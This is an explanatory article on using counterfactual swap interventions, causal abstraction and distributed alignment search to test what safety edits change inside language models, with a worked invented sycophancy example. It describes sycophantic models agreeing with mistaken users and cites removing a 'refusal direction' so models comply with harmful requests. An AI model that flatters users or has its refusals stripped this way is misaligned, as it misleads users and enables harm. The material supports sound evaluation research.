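# Using Counterfactual Swap Interventions to Check What a Safety Edit Changed in a Language Model

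## Safety edits and why a change in behavior does not show what was changed

A safety edit is a change that developers make to a language model's weights, or to its internal activity while it runs, to stop an unwanted behavior, such as explaining how to build a weapon or agreeing with whatever the user believes. They usually check the edit by running the model on test prompts and counting how often the behavior still appears. A count near zero is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the edit changed inside the model, because quite different internal changes can give the same count. One way to find out is to use counterfactual swap interventions. The experimenter copies part of the model's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, then compares the output with what a stated causal hypothesis predicts.

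### The inside of a transformer

Almost all language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba that comes up later, has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers in each vector.

A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions. In "Anna lost her keys", for example, it can carry information about Anna to the position of "her". The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at that position instead of overwriting it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector after a layer as the sum of the vector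 before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. This running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and the model predicts the next token from its final value.

Weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input, while activations are numbers the model computes from each input. For example, the residual stream at layer 15 on the fourth token is an activation, and that layer and token position are its site. Researchers often measure how far an activation extends along a direction in its 1,024-dimensional space, because many concepts seem to correspond more closely to a direction than to any single number in the activation.

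### Kinds of safety edit

The lightest kind of edit adds a steering vector. A researcher computes the vector by running the model on prompts that show a behavior and prompts that show its opposite, then taking the difference between the average activations. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives "Truthful" and "Deceptive" as one contrasting pair. The researcher then adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text.

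Removing a direction is similar, except that the amount depends on the input. If *d* is a direction of length one and *h* is the activation, the edit computes how much of *h* lies along *d* and subtracts exactly that:

*h′ = h − d(dᵀh)*

An activation with 3 units along *d* ends up with none, and so does one with −2.

Other edits change the weights, sometimes only a chosen few and sometimes all of them by a calculated amount. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* briefly trains two copies of a model, one toward a behavior and one toward its opposite. It subtracts one copy's weight changes from the other's, then adds the difference to the model's weights or subtracts it from them. This method reduces sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Fine-tuning continues training on examples of the wanted behavior and lets gradient descent adjust the weights. Unlearning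 also trains the model, but aims to remove specified knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen, while keeping the rest.

### When a weight edit is a form of steering

These kinds overlap. Many layers multiply their input by a weight matrix and then add a fixed vector called a bias. Adding a steering vector to such a layer's output is the same as changing its bias, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out. Removing a direction *d* is also exactly equivalent to a change in the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) explain that replacing each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with *W − ddᵀW* leaves its output with no component along *d*.

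A much-discussed case from November 2026 shows how easy the equivalence is to miss. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without gradient training. The small model tends to repeat the same lines of reasoning until it reaches its length limit. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Looping isn't dangerous, but many safety edits take the same approach of finding the internal source of a bad behavior and changing it.

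*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the steps from the logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a piece of productive reasoning with a looping version of it. The difference between the average activations on the productive and looping texts gave a "loop direction" *u*. The columns of an MLP output matrix are the vectors that the MLP can add to the residual stream. Astra took selected columns in layers 15 and 19 and subtracted six times each column's component along *u*. Subtracting the component once would have removed it, but subtracting it six times reverses it, so a column that wrote +1 along *u* now writes −5.

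The edit adds some amount of *u* to the residual stream at each token, depending on the current activations. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, therefore describe it as a special case of activation steering and dispute the claim that Astra was editing weights in some new, "native" way. They are right about the mechanics, because the direction came from contrasting texts, as is standard in steering, and the weights only stored it.

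Even a constant steering vector can end up in a weight matrix. Glass and colleagues say that it cannot, since a matrix only transforms what comes in, and Qwen3.5's linear layers have no biases to hold one. But Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned small sets of weights in the same Qwen model on its own correct answers, and the changes gathered on a few internal channels that hardly vary. One channel in layer 2 averages −2.69 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Change the weights that multiply such a channel and almost the same vector appears at every position, whatever the text. Syed checked this on an edit confined to four such channels by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model instead. On 96 problems the vectors scored 45.8%, the edited weights 42.7% and the untouched model 11.5%. (The match was not complete: the edited model brought its reasoning to an end on 69 problems,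 the model with the vectors on 57.)

### Four explanations for one result

Suppose a damp patch keeps appearing on a bedroom ceiling, and it dries after a builder visits. The dry ceiling would look the same to the owner whichever of several things the builder did. The builder may have replaced the cracked tile that let the rain in. Or the builder may have cleared a gutter that overflowed on the same wet nights but had nothing to do with the patch, and the ladder happened to press the cracked tile shut for the time being. The builder may also have covered the ceiling with waterproof paint, leaving a puddle above it, or put a tray in the loft with a pump that carries the water away.

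With a safety edit, the cracked tile is the target variable, the internal quantity that causes the behavior and that the edit should remove or change. When the behavior stops, there are four things that may have happened:

- The edit removed the target variable.
- The edit removed a correlate, meaning a quantity that varies with the target variable in the test data but does not cause the behavior.
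- The edit blocked the output. The model still computes the variable, but it no longer reaches the text.
- The edit added a new mechanism that hides the variable or cancels its effect.

Cleanly removing a correlate that does not cause the behavior should leave the behavior unchanged. But edits are not clean, and a push along almost any direction can have effects that its label does not predict. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third. So an edit along a "deception direction" may well stop deceptive answers even if the network does not use that direction to represent deception.

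Astra's edit to Qwen seems to me to offset the cause of the loops more than remove it. In Barry's account, removing the component along *u* from every column in the two layers raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, and subtracting three times the component raised it further, to 48%. (A random direction gave 12.5%, so the choice of direction did matter.) Syed measured the cosine between the residual stream and *u* on looping text, where 0 means no alignment and 1 means exact alignment. At layer 15 it fell from 0.214 in the original model to 0.065 after Astra's edit. The edited columns write strongly against *u*, but the total is still slightly positive, so the rest of the network appears to keep writing along *u*.

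Syed's own edit stops the loops in a different way. It sits in layers 0 to 2, its vectors are nearly at right angles to *u*, and it leaves the cosine on looping text almost unchanged, at 0.206. Location is also weak evidence of where a behavior came from, at least for an edit as large as Astra's. When Syed trained 1,398 weights at random positions, accuracy reached only 16.3%, against 42.9% for the same number of weights chosen by gradient. But with 139,750 weights, about the size of Astra's edit, random positions did as well as chosen ones.

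The distinction between the four explanations matters because they predict different behavior on new inputs. If the edit removed the target variable, the behavior should stay away however a user phrases the request. If it removed only a correlate, the behavior may return when a prompt involves the variable without that correlate. If it blocked an output, the behavior may reappear in another language or format, and a mechanism that hides the behavior works only on inputs that trigger it. The two Qwen edits also diverge on new inputs, though nobody designed them to. Both help on mathematics, but on 164 programming problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model finished its reasoning on 61, Astra's version on 105 and Syed's 139,750-weight version on 36.

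Further training can also bring back a behavior that an edit suppressed while leaving the edit almost untouched in the weights. Glass and colleagues edited the weights of five models to remove or weaken a "refusal direction", which made the models comply with harmful requests. This is the reverse of a safety edit but uses the same technique. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on an ordinary instruction dataset in which roughly one example in a thousand was a refusal, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. By their measure, only about 1% of the lost strength along the refusal direction had returned, so the refusals came back by some other path, which they did not trace. When they used reinforcement learning against a reward model instead, the refusal rate stayed at 7%. Neither the first round of test prompts nor an inspection of the weights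 will reveal that a suppressed behavior has returned in this way.

### Reading a variable and using it

To look for the target variable inside the edited model, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. If a probe can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using only the activations at layer 12, then layer 12 contains information about harmfulness.

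A probe can find information that the model does not use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that early work largely assumed the model did use it. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later ones, or the probe may be picking up a correlate. The probe may also be learning the task itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which probes scored 97.5% on a real property and 91.9% on a control task, where the labels carry no real information about the property. A failed probe does not show that an edit worked either, since the variable may survive in a form too complicated for that probe to read.

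*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and outputs their sum. Its middle layer has three units, which hold *i + j*, *i + j + k* and *k*. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0, so the network copies its answer from the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe can still read *i + j* perfectly from the first unit, which could mislead someone into concluding that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

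A swap reveals the mistake. The base input, whose run the experimenter will alter, is 2, 5, 1. Its middle layer holds 7, 8 and 1, and the output is 8. The source input, which supplies the replacement value, is 6, 3, 2, and its middle layer holds 9, 11 and 2. The experimenter runs the base input again but replaces the 7 in the first unit with the source's 9. If the network got its answer by adding *k* to that unit, the output would become 9 + 1 = 10, but it stays at 8. If the experimenter instead replaces only the 8 in the second unit with the source's 11, the output becomes 11.

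One could also test whether the model uses the information by erasing it and checking whether the behavior gets worse. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behavior does not prove the model didn't use the information, because a second copy or another pathway may have taken over, and that changed behavior may only mean the erasure damaged something else. A swap can have some of the same problems, but it inserts a definite value from another input, so one can predict what the output should become, whereas with erasure one can mostly predict only that something will get worse.

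In a language model, the base input might be a request for a bread recipe and the source input a request for a bomb recipe. The experimenter copies the residual stream at the last token of a middle layer from the source run into the base run. If the model then refuses to give the bread recipe, the copied state contained something the model uses when it refuses. It also contained everything else the model had computed there about bombs, recipes and the wording of the request, so the refusal alone does not show which part caused it.

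## How a swap is run and scored

In the bread and bomb example, the experimenter copied everything the model had computed at one site, so they could not tell which part caused the refusal. A more informative test starts with a guess about how the model reaches its answer. The guess must be precise enough that some outputs would count against it. Researchers write it as a high-level causal model, a small explicit algorithm whose intermediate steps might correspond to parts of the network's internal state.

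### One swap, step by step

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* also uses three-number addition to explain the full procedure. Take again the hypothesis that a network adds the first two numbers, *a* and *b*, and then adds the third, *c*. As a high-level model, this is:

*S = a + b*

*output = S + c*

To test this on a network that adds correctly by an unknown method, the experimenter picks a site that may hold *S* and two inputs, say (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source.

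The prediction comes from the high-level model alone. *S* is 3 and the output is 6 on the base input, while *S* is 9 and the output is 15 on the source input. If *S* takes its source value and *c* keeps its base value, the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12.

The experimenter then makes the matching swap in the network by copying the state at the chosen site from the source run into the base run. An output of 12 agrees with the high-level model. An output of 6 would mean the site had no effect, and 15 would suggest it holds the whole sum.

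A swap copies a state instead of writing in a 9 by hand because nobody knows in advance what pattern of activations the network uses for 9. A run in which *a + b* is 9 supplies the pattern, if there is one. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) points out that the input and the high-level model together determine what the copied state should mean.

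An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so swapping the sum of any two of them adds 6. A site that held *b + c* would also give 12. The source input (2, 4, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
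| *a + b* | 12 | 9 |
| *a + c* | 12 | 13 |
| *b + c* | 12 | 14 |
| *a + b + c* | 15 | 15 |

Experimenters therefore run many swaps and try to choose pairs of inputs for which rival hypotheses imply different results. If each of the three numbers can be anything from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs.

### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

If every one of those million swaps gives the predicted output, the high-level model has passed the test for *S*. Write *H* for the high-level model, *N* for the network and *L* for the site. The condition is that, for every base input *b* and source input *s*,

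*H(b; S ← s) = N(b; L ← s)*

where the arrow means that *S* or *L* takes the value it has on the source input. When the same holds for the other variables, *H* is a causal abstraction of *N*.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the general definition. They treat the network as a causal model too, with activations as its variables. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own set of activations, with no overlaps, and can leave some activations out. It also includes a map *τ* that translates activations into high-level values. Each intervention *i* on whole sets of aligned activations then has a counterpart *ω(i)* on the high-level variables, and *H* is a "constructive abstraction" of *N* if, for all of them,

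*τ(N after i) = H after ω(i)*

Intervening in the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running it in the high-level model.

The translation is usually obvious for inputs and outputs, but someone has to define it for intermediate steps. In the article, each internal state gets the value that the high-level model computes on the same input. If two inputs produce the same state but different high-level values, the translation assigns two values to one state, and the abstraction does not hold under that alignment.

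The article checks the definition on a network small enough to test completely. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The natural high-level model computes whether each pair matches, then whether those two results agree. The researchers set the network's weights by hand so that four activations depend on the first pair and four on the second. For example, the answer is False for a base input of two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. When the four second-pair activations are replaced with those from a source input that ends in two triangles, the network returns True, as the high-level model predicts. Three shapes in four positions give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to pair a base with one source and 531,441 ways to swap both variables using a separate source for each. The network agrees with the high-level model in every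 case.

Trained networks seldom do so well, and researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that come out as predicted. For a set *D* of base and source pairs,

*IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b; L ← s) = H(b; S ← s)]*

where the sum runs over the pairs in *D*, and the term 1[…] is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. If every source is identical to its base, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

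IIA is one of a family of graded measures. To build one, a researcher decides how often to try each intervention, how to score the similarity of the two results and how to summarize the scores. IIA scores a match as 1 and anything else as 0, then takes the average. An older definition takes the worst case instead. The choice matters for a safety edit because the average can be 99% even if the hypothesis is wrong on a small group of prompts.

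A swap can also succeed at a site that has no effect on the output. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (2, 1, 8), *S* is 3 in both runs, so the predicted output stays at 6 and such a site would pass. This is common when the only answers are yes and no. If the high-level model predicts a changed answer on 40% of pairs, a site with no effect scores 60%. An IIA therefore needs a baseline for comparison, or a separate score for the pairs on which the answer should change.

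An IIA of 80% is hard to interpret, even with a baseline. The high-level model may be right about most inputs and wrong about a few, or it may be wrong about all of them and still predict the right output most of the time. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* addresses this by looking for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, agrees with the high-level model. The network was BERT, an early transformer from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The researchers took 1,000 examples and ran a million swaps at each site. They found sizable sets for almost every step of the high-level model, and much smaller ones in an older type of network that had learned the task badly. Their claim about what BERT computes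 covers only the examples in those sets.

In the same experiment, swaps were much more selective than probes. Probes detected the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, such as "bread" and "bread", at nearly every site the researchers examined, but swaps worked at only a few.

### Swapping only part of a state

So far each variable has had its own activations. Networks often mix several variables across the same ones, and copying individual activations then gives misleading results. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that takes two truth values, coded as 1 and 0, and returns True only if both are true. It has two hidden units:

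*h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂*

*h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂*

The network returns True if *h₁ + h₂* is more than 1.8. The base input is (False, True) and the source input is (True, True). If the first hidden unit stores the first input, copying the source's *h₁* into the base run should have the same effect as changing the first input to True, and the network should return True. But the sum after the copy is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still returns False.

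The hypothesis was almost right. The network does store the first input separately, but along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead of in one unit. A subspace swap copies only the part of the state that lies along chosen directions:

*h′ = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)*

The matrix *P* has one column for each direction, and its columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying the difference between the source and base states by *Pᵀ* gives the amount they differ along each direction, and multiplying those amounts by *P* gives a vector to add to the base state. The result matches the source along the columns of *P* and the base in every other direction. With a single column *d*, this is the same as removing the base state's component along *d*, as some safety edits do, and then adding the source's component.

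In the example, swapping along (0.94, 0.34) brings the total to 1.88, and the network returns True. It also returns True when the source is (True, False), because the swap takes the first input from the source and leaves the second unchanged. Whole-state patching would copy both units from (True, False) and reproduce the source's answer, False.

Here *P* can be read directly from the weights. In a large network nobody knows the right directions, so distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns them by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a site, a number of directions and a high-level variable, then starts with arbitrary directions. For each base and source pair, DAS performs the subspace swap, lets the network finish its run and compares the output with the high-level model's prediction. The loss is the cross-entropy between them,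 which is high when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts *P* to reduce the loss while the network's weights stay fixed.

DAS removes the need to test every group of activations by hand. But because it searches for directions that produce the predicted outputs, it can find some that have an effect the network does not normally produce.

### What the first studies found

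Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network trained on the matching-pairs task. The best subspaces in its first hidden layer reached an IIA of 100%. The best groups of individual activations, found by exhaustive search, reached only 60%, so a search limited to individual activations would have missed most of the structure. They also tested a high-level model that stores only the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. That algorithm also solves the task, but its IIA was about 50%, no better than chance. These scores are somewhat generous because they come from the training pairs and the best of three runs.

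A second experiment also reached 100%, but the label on the variable was wrong, or at least incomplete. BERT judged sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and DAS found a subspace that behaved like the variable "the first word implies the second". The researchers then split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word (IIA 98%). So the network was storing the two words separately, and later layers could work out the relation. In the matching-pairs network, by contrast, the subspace for "the first pair matches" did not split into the objects themselves.

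Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that was large for this kind of work at the time. They extended DAS so that it also learns how many directions to swap. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to say yes if the amount fell within the range and no otherwise. It was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four algorithms, any of which would solve the task perfectly:

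| Variable in the high-level model | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check limits fit much better than the other two. IIA can be higher than the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes replaces a faulty state with a good one. Changing the task after fixing the directions gave more convincing evidence. Wu and colleagues learned directions for the lower limit with a range of $5.49 to $8.49 and tested them with $2.51 to $5.51, where the IIA was 0.95. When they told Alpaca to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no", the directions for the two limits still scored 0.83. An untrained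 network of the same design scored 0.69 on the original prompts, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but zero on the changed ones.

Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 100% would show that a researcher had found a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. A low score is harder to interpret, because the variable may be there in a form that no set of directions can isolate, or the right algorithm may be one that nobody thought to test.

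For some years each group tested its methods on its own tasks, so the scores were hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to provide common tasks and models. One of its two tracks uses swaps to score how well a method locates a given high-level variable. In the initial results, DAS did best on this track, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to break activations down into many rarely active components. The comparison somewhat favors DAS because, unlike sparse autoencoders, it is trained on the high-level model's predictions.

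In the other track, the goal is to find the circuit behind a behavior, meaning a set of components and connections that is enough to produce it. EAP-IG generally does best on this track, according to *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026). EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection, because running all the swaps would take too long.

### The choice of variable

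A high IIA means little if almost any network would get it. Pîslar and colleagues show this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, which they fine-tuned until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. They then used DAS to look for seven variables at each layer: each number alone, the sum of each pair and the sum of all three.

Each number had its own subspace up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the full sum had one. In between, a split into *a + b* and *c* fitted better than the alternatives, probably because GPT-2 cannot attend to later tokens, so when it processes *b* it has access to *a* but not *c*.

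The full sum, however, had an IIA of 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the model had apparently not added anything yet. The full sum determines the answer, so swapping it copies everything the answer depends on. The network then gives the source's answer whether the copied state contains a finished sum or three separate numbers, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model has computed the sum. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model.

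Partial scores are a problem again in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network may handle different inputs differently, so they combine hypotheses by assigning some inputs to one high-level model, some to another, and any that fit neither to the trivial model. They call the share of inputs assigned outside the trivial model the "strength" of the hypothesis. Assigning every input to the trivial model guarantees an IIA of 100% but a strength of zero.

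They tried this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. With no failed swaps allowed, each single hypothesis they compared covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. These figures slightly overstate how well the combinations do, because the inputs are assigned to hypotheses after the swap results are known. A combination would be more persuasive if one could say beforehand which inputs belong to which hypothesis.

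Senthil Kumar's study shows that a poor choice of variable can hide what an edit changed in a model. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Tom and Ana went to the beach, Tom gave the towel to", where the answer is "Ana". Earlier research on GPT-2 small had identified 26 attention heads (the units that make up attention) and given each a role. According to that research, subject-inhibition heads steer the model away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads then copy the other name to the output.

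Senthil Kumar's method, circuit condensation, concentrates a behavior in fewer connections. It removes the least important connections, then trains a small set of added weights until the model reproduces its original outputs through the connections that remain. If accuracy or general language ability drops too far, it undoes the step and tries a smaller cut. In GPT-2 small, this left 24 heads, 17 of which had a role in the earlier account. A circuit with the same accuracy, found without changing any weights, had 61 heads.

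Senthil Kumar then ran swaps on the condensed circuit, the comparison circuit and the unmodified model, using the same high-level model and the same connections in each:

| What was swapped | Condensed circuit | Comparison circuit | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variable (name-mover heads to the output) | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Intermediate variable (subject-inhibition heads to name-mover heads) | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
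| Control for the intermediate variable (heads with no known role) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The three differ little on the output variable, because the answer is more or less settled once the name-mover heads have run, and copying their output copies the answer. Their scores differ widely on the intermediate variable, which the network still has to process further to reach an answer. Each score comes from three runs of 200 prompt pairs each, and the ranges across runs do not overlap.

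The swap probably fails more often in the unmodified model because other heads carry some of the same information and the swap doesn't change them. Condensation removes many of these alternative routes. The difference in size between the two circuits may also explain some of the gap. When Senthil Kumar cut the comparison circuit to the same number of connections as the condensed one, it stopped working in two of the three runs. In the third it scored 0.845, against 0.965 for the condensed circuit. Still, someone who had swapped only the output variable would have concluded that condensation had not changed the mechanism.

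### Causal tracing, path patching and causal scrubbing

Several other well-known methods also replace internal states. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; preprint of the 2025 article) fits them into the same framework.

Researchers use causal tracing to find the sites that matter when a model recalls a fact. They add noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" in a prompt so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restore the original state at one site and check whether the answer comes back. This is a swap with the noisy prompt as the base and the clean prompt as the source. The high-level model is simple. A post from the Stanford AI Lab describes causal mediation analysis, the wider family of methods, as testing a chain of three variables: input, something in the middle, and output. A successful trace therefore shows that the site carries something the answer depends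 on, but not what it is.

An ordinary swap at a site affects every later component that reads from it. Path patching changes what one chosen component receives and leaves the others with their original input. It does this by setting a state to the value it would have had if the experimenter had made an earlier swap. Senthil Kumar's intermediate variable needs this precision because it concerns only what subject-inhibition heads send to name-mover heads.

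Causal scrubbing instead replaces a state with one from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, which should leave the behavior unchanged. If a site holds *a + b*, replacing its state on (1, 2, 3) with its state from (3, 0, 8) should still give the answer 6. A site that does nothing would pass this test too, so causal scrubbing also replaces the states that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with states from unrelated inputs. If the network relies on any of those states, its answers get worse.

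## Turning a swap into a test of an edit

A swap tests a claim about one model, and a safety edit produces a slightly different model. To find out what the edit changed, an experimenter can run the same swaps before and after it and compare the results with each explanation's predictions. This works only if the swaps separate the target variable from its correlates, which depends mostly on the choice of input pairs.

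### Choosing the pairs

Suppose a model tends to agree with users who are wrong. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model says Canberra, but if the user adds "I'm certain it's Sydney", it says Sydney. The developer thinks the target variable is which answer the user endorses. People who volunteer an answer often sound sure of it, so the user's confidence is a likely correlate. A swap between a prompt with no opinion and one with "I'm certain it's Sydney" would change both the endorsed answer and the user's confidence.

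Two kinds of pairs distinguish them. In an answer pair, one user is certain it's Sydney and the other is certain it's Melbourne. In a tone pair, one user is certain it's Sydney and the other is guessing it's Sydney. Both cities are wrong, so neither kind of pair changes whether the user is right.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark around the same problem, using facts about cities and other things. In one example, the base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city". If the experimenter swaps only the part of the state that holds the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same swap into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. *HyperDAS* (2025) describes the benchmark's two scores as simple proportions:

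*Cause = share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to the source's value*

*Iso = share of swaps that leave an untargeted attribute at the base's value*

Huang and colleagues average the two into a "Disentangle" score. In Meta's Llama2-7B, whole-state patching scored 40.5% on cities and other items not used in training. DAS scored 56.5%, and a multi-task version, which also trains the subspace to leave other attributes alone, scored 60.1%.

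Like IIA, these scores need a baseline. The benchmark mostly uses questions that the model already answers correctly, so making no swap would give an Iso of about 100%, a Cause near zero and an average of about 50%. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports that, in the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, doing nothing scored 100% for a variable that should not affect the answer.

Paris and Tokyo differ in every attribute, so RAVEL relies on the subspace to isolate one attribute. With the sycophancy pairs, the experimenter can word the two inputs so that they differ in a single respect. Even patching the whole state is then informative, because the copied state differs from the one it replaces only as a result of that change.

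Some variables may be impossible to separate. Huang and colleagues could not find a subspace that changed a city's country without also changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude. All five supervised methods they tried struggled with the same pairs. If a target variable and its correlate are entangled like this, an edit to that part of the network probably can't remove one without affecting the other.

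The prompts in a pair can also differ in more ways than the experimenter intended. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The model then had to explain its choice. For the paired prompt, Eftekharizadeh kept the model's answer the same but made the expert endorse a different wrong option. This changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the model. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

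The prompts in a pair should also have the same number of tokens. In an early version of the experiment they didn't, so copying states position by position put states from the cue onto words of the question. On a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself, the copied states moved the output by 0.194 when they came from a run with the original cue and by 0.189 when they came from a run with a different one, so almost none of the effect depended on the cue's content. With prompts of matched length, the difference between the two cues was indistinguishable from zero.

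### Checking the inputs before the swaps

Before running any swaps, the developer should check that the supposed target variable drives the behavior at all. The easiest way is to edit prompts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this in a system called CHIVE, developed in a fellowship program at Anthropic:

1. It samples 30 responses to each prompt from the model under study.
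2. A second model looks through them for unexpected behavior.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior. In each, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behavior occurs.
4. An independent judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, and the agent can check whether it does.

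In the sycophancy example, the developer could change "Sydney" to "Melbourne" in some prompts and "certain" to "guessing" in others. If the second change affects how often the model agrees, tone is a cause of the behavior. But prompt edits can't show where the model stores either variable or what a safety edit did to it.

Reading the activations would not have replaced these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave some agents one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity, then asked them to predict whether a prompt edit would change a behavior. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcript. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that researchers should ideally verify causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations,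 but warn that isolating the suspected cause is often difficult.

### An invented example

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the sycophantic model on conversations in which the assistant politely corrects mistaken users. On the test prompts, the rate of agreement falls from 93% to 4%. In both the training and the test prompts, the mistaken users sound sure of themselves. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

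An experimenter now runs whole-state swaps at the last token of the user's message in layer 16. They chose this site using other pairs, so that the test results would not overstate its effect. In each swap, both runs come from the same model, either the original or the edited one. Copying states between the two models is a separate test.

The experimenter records the model's answer and which of the two wrong cities it assigns the higher probability. A model that outputs "Canberra" may still give Sydney a higher probability than Melbourne because the user mentioned Sydney. Eftekharizadeh likewise measures both the text and the probabilities, since a small change in the probabilities often leaves the text unchanged.

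If the account of the original model is right, answer swaps should work before the edit and tone swaps should do nothing. The four explanations make different predictions for the edited model:

- If training removed the target variable, answer swaps should affect neither the text nor the probabilities, whatever the user's tone.
- If training removed only the model's representation of tone, tone swaps should do nothing and answer swaps should work as before.
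- If training blocked agreement from reaching the text, answer swaps should leave the text alone for every tone, but may still affect the probabilities.
- If training added a mechanism that hides the user's answer, answer swaps should fail to change the text on inputs that trigger the mechanism and succeed on others.

The experimenter also needs a variable that the edit should have spared. Here it is the country in the question, with no opinion from the user. These swaps should work equally well before and after the edit. The results for 100 pairs of each kind are:

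| Pairs | What the experimenter counts | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answers, both users sure | Model switches to the source's city | 93 | 4 |
| The same pairs | Source's city becomes likelier than the base's | 97 | 91 |
| Different answers, both users hesitant | Model switches to the source's city | 90 | 86 |
| Same answer, different tones | Model's answer changes | 5 | 82 |
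| Different countries, no opinion | Model switches to the source's capital | 96 | 95 |

The explanation that fits the swap results is that training added a mechanism that overrides the user's answer when the user sounds sure, so the model will still agree with a user who says "I'm guessing it's Sydney." Training did not remove the target variable, because answer swaps still work for hesitant users and still affect the probabilities for confident ones. It did not remove tone either, since tone now matters far more than before. A general block on agreement would have stopped the switches among hesitant users too.

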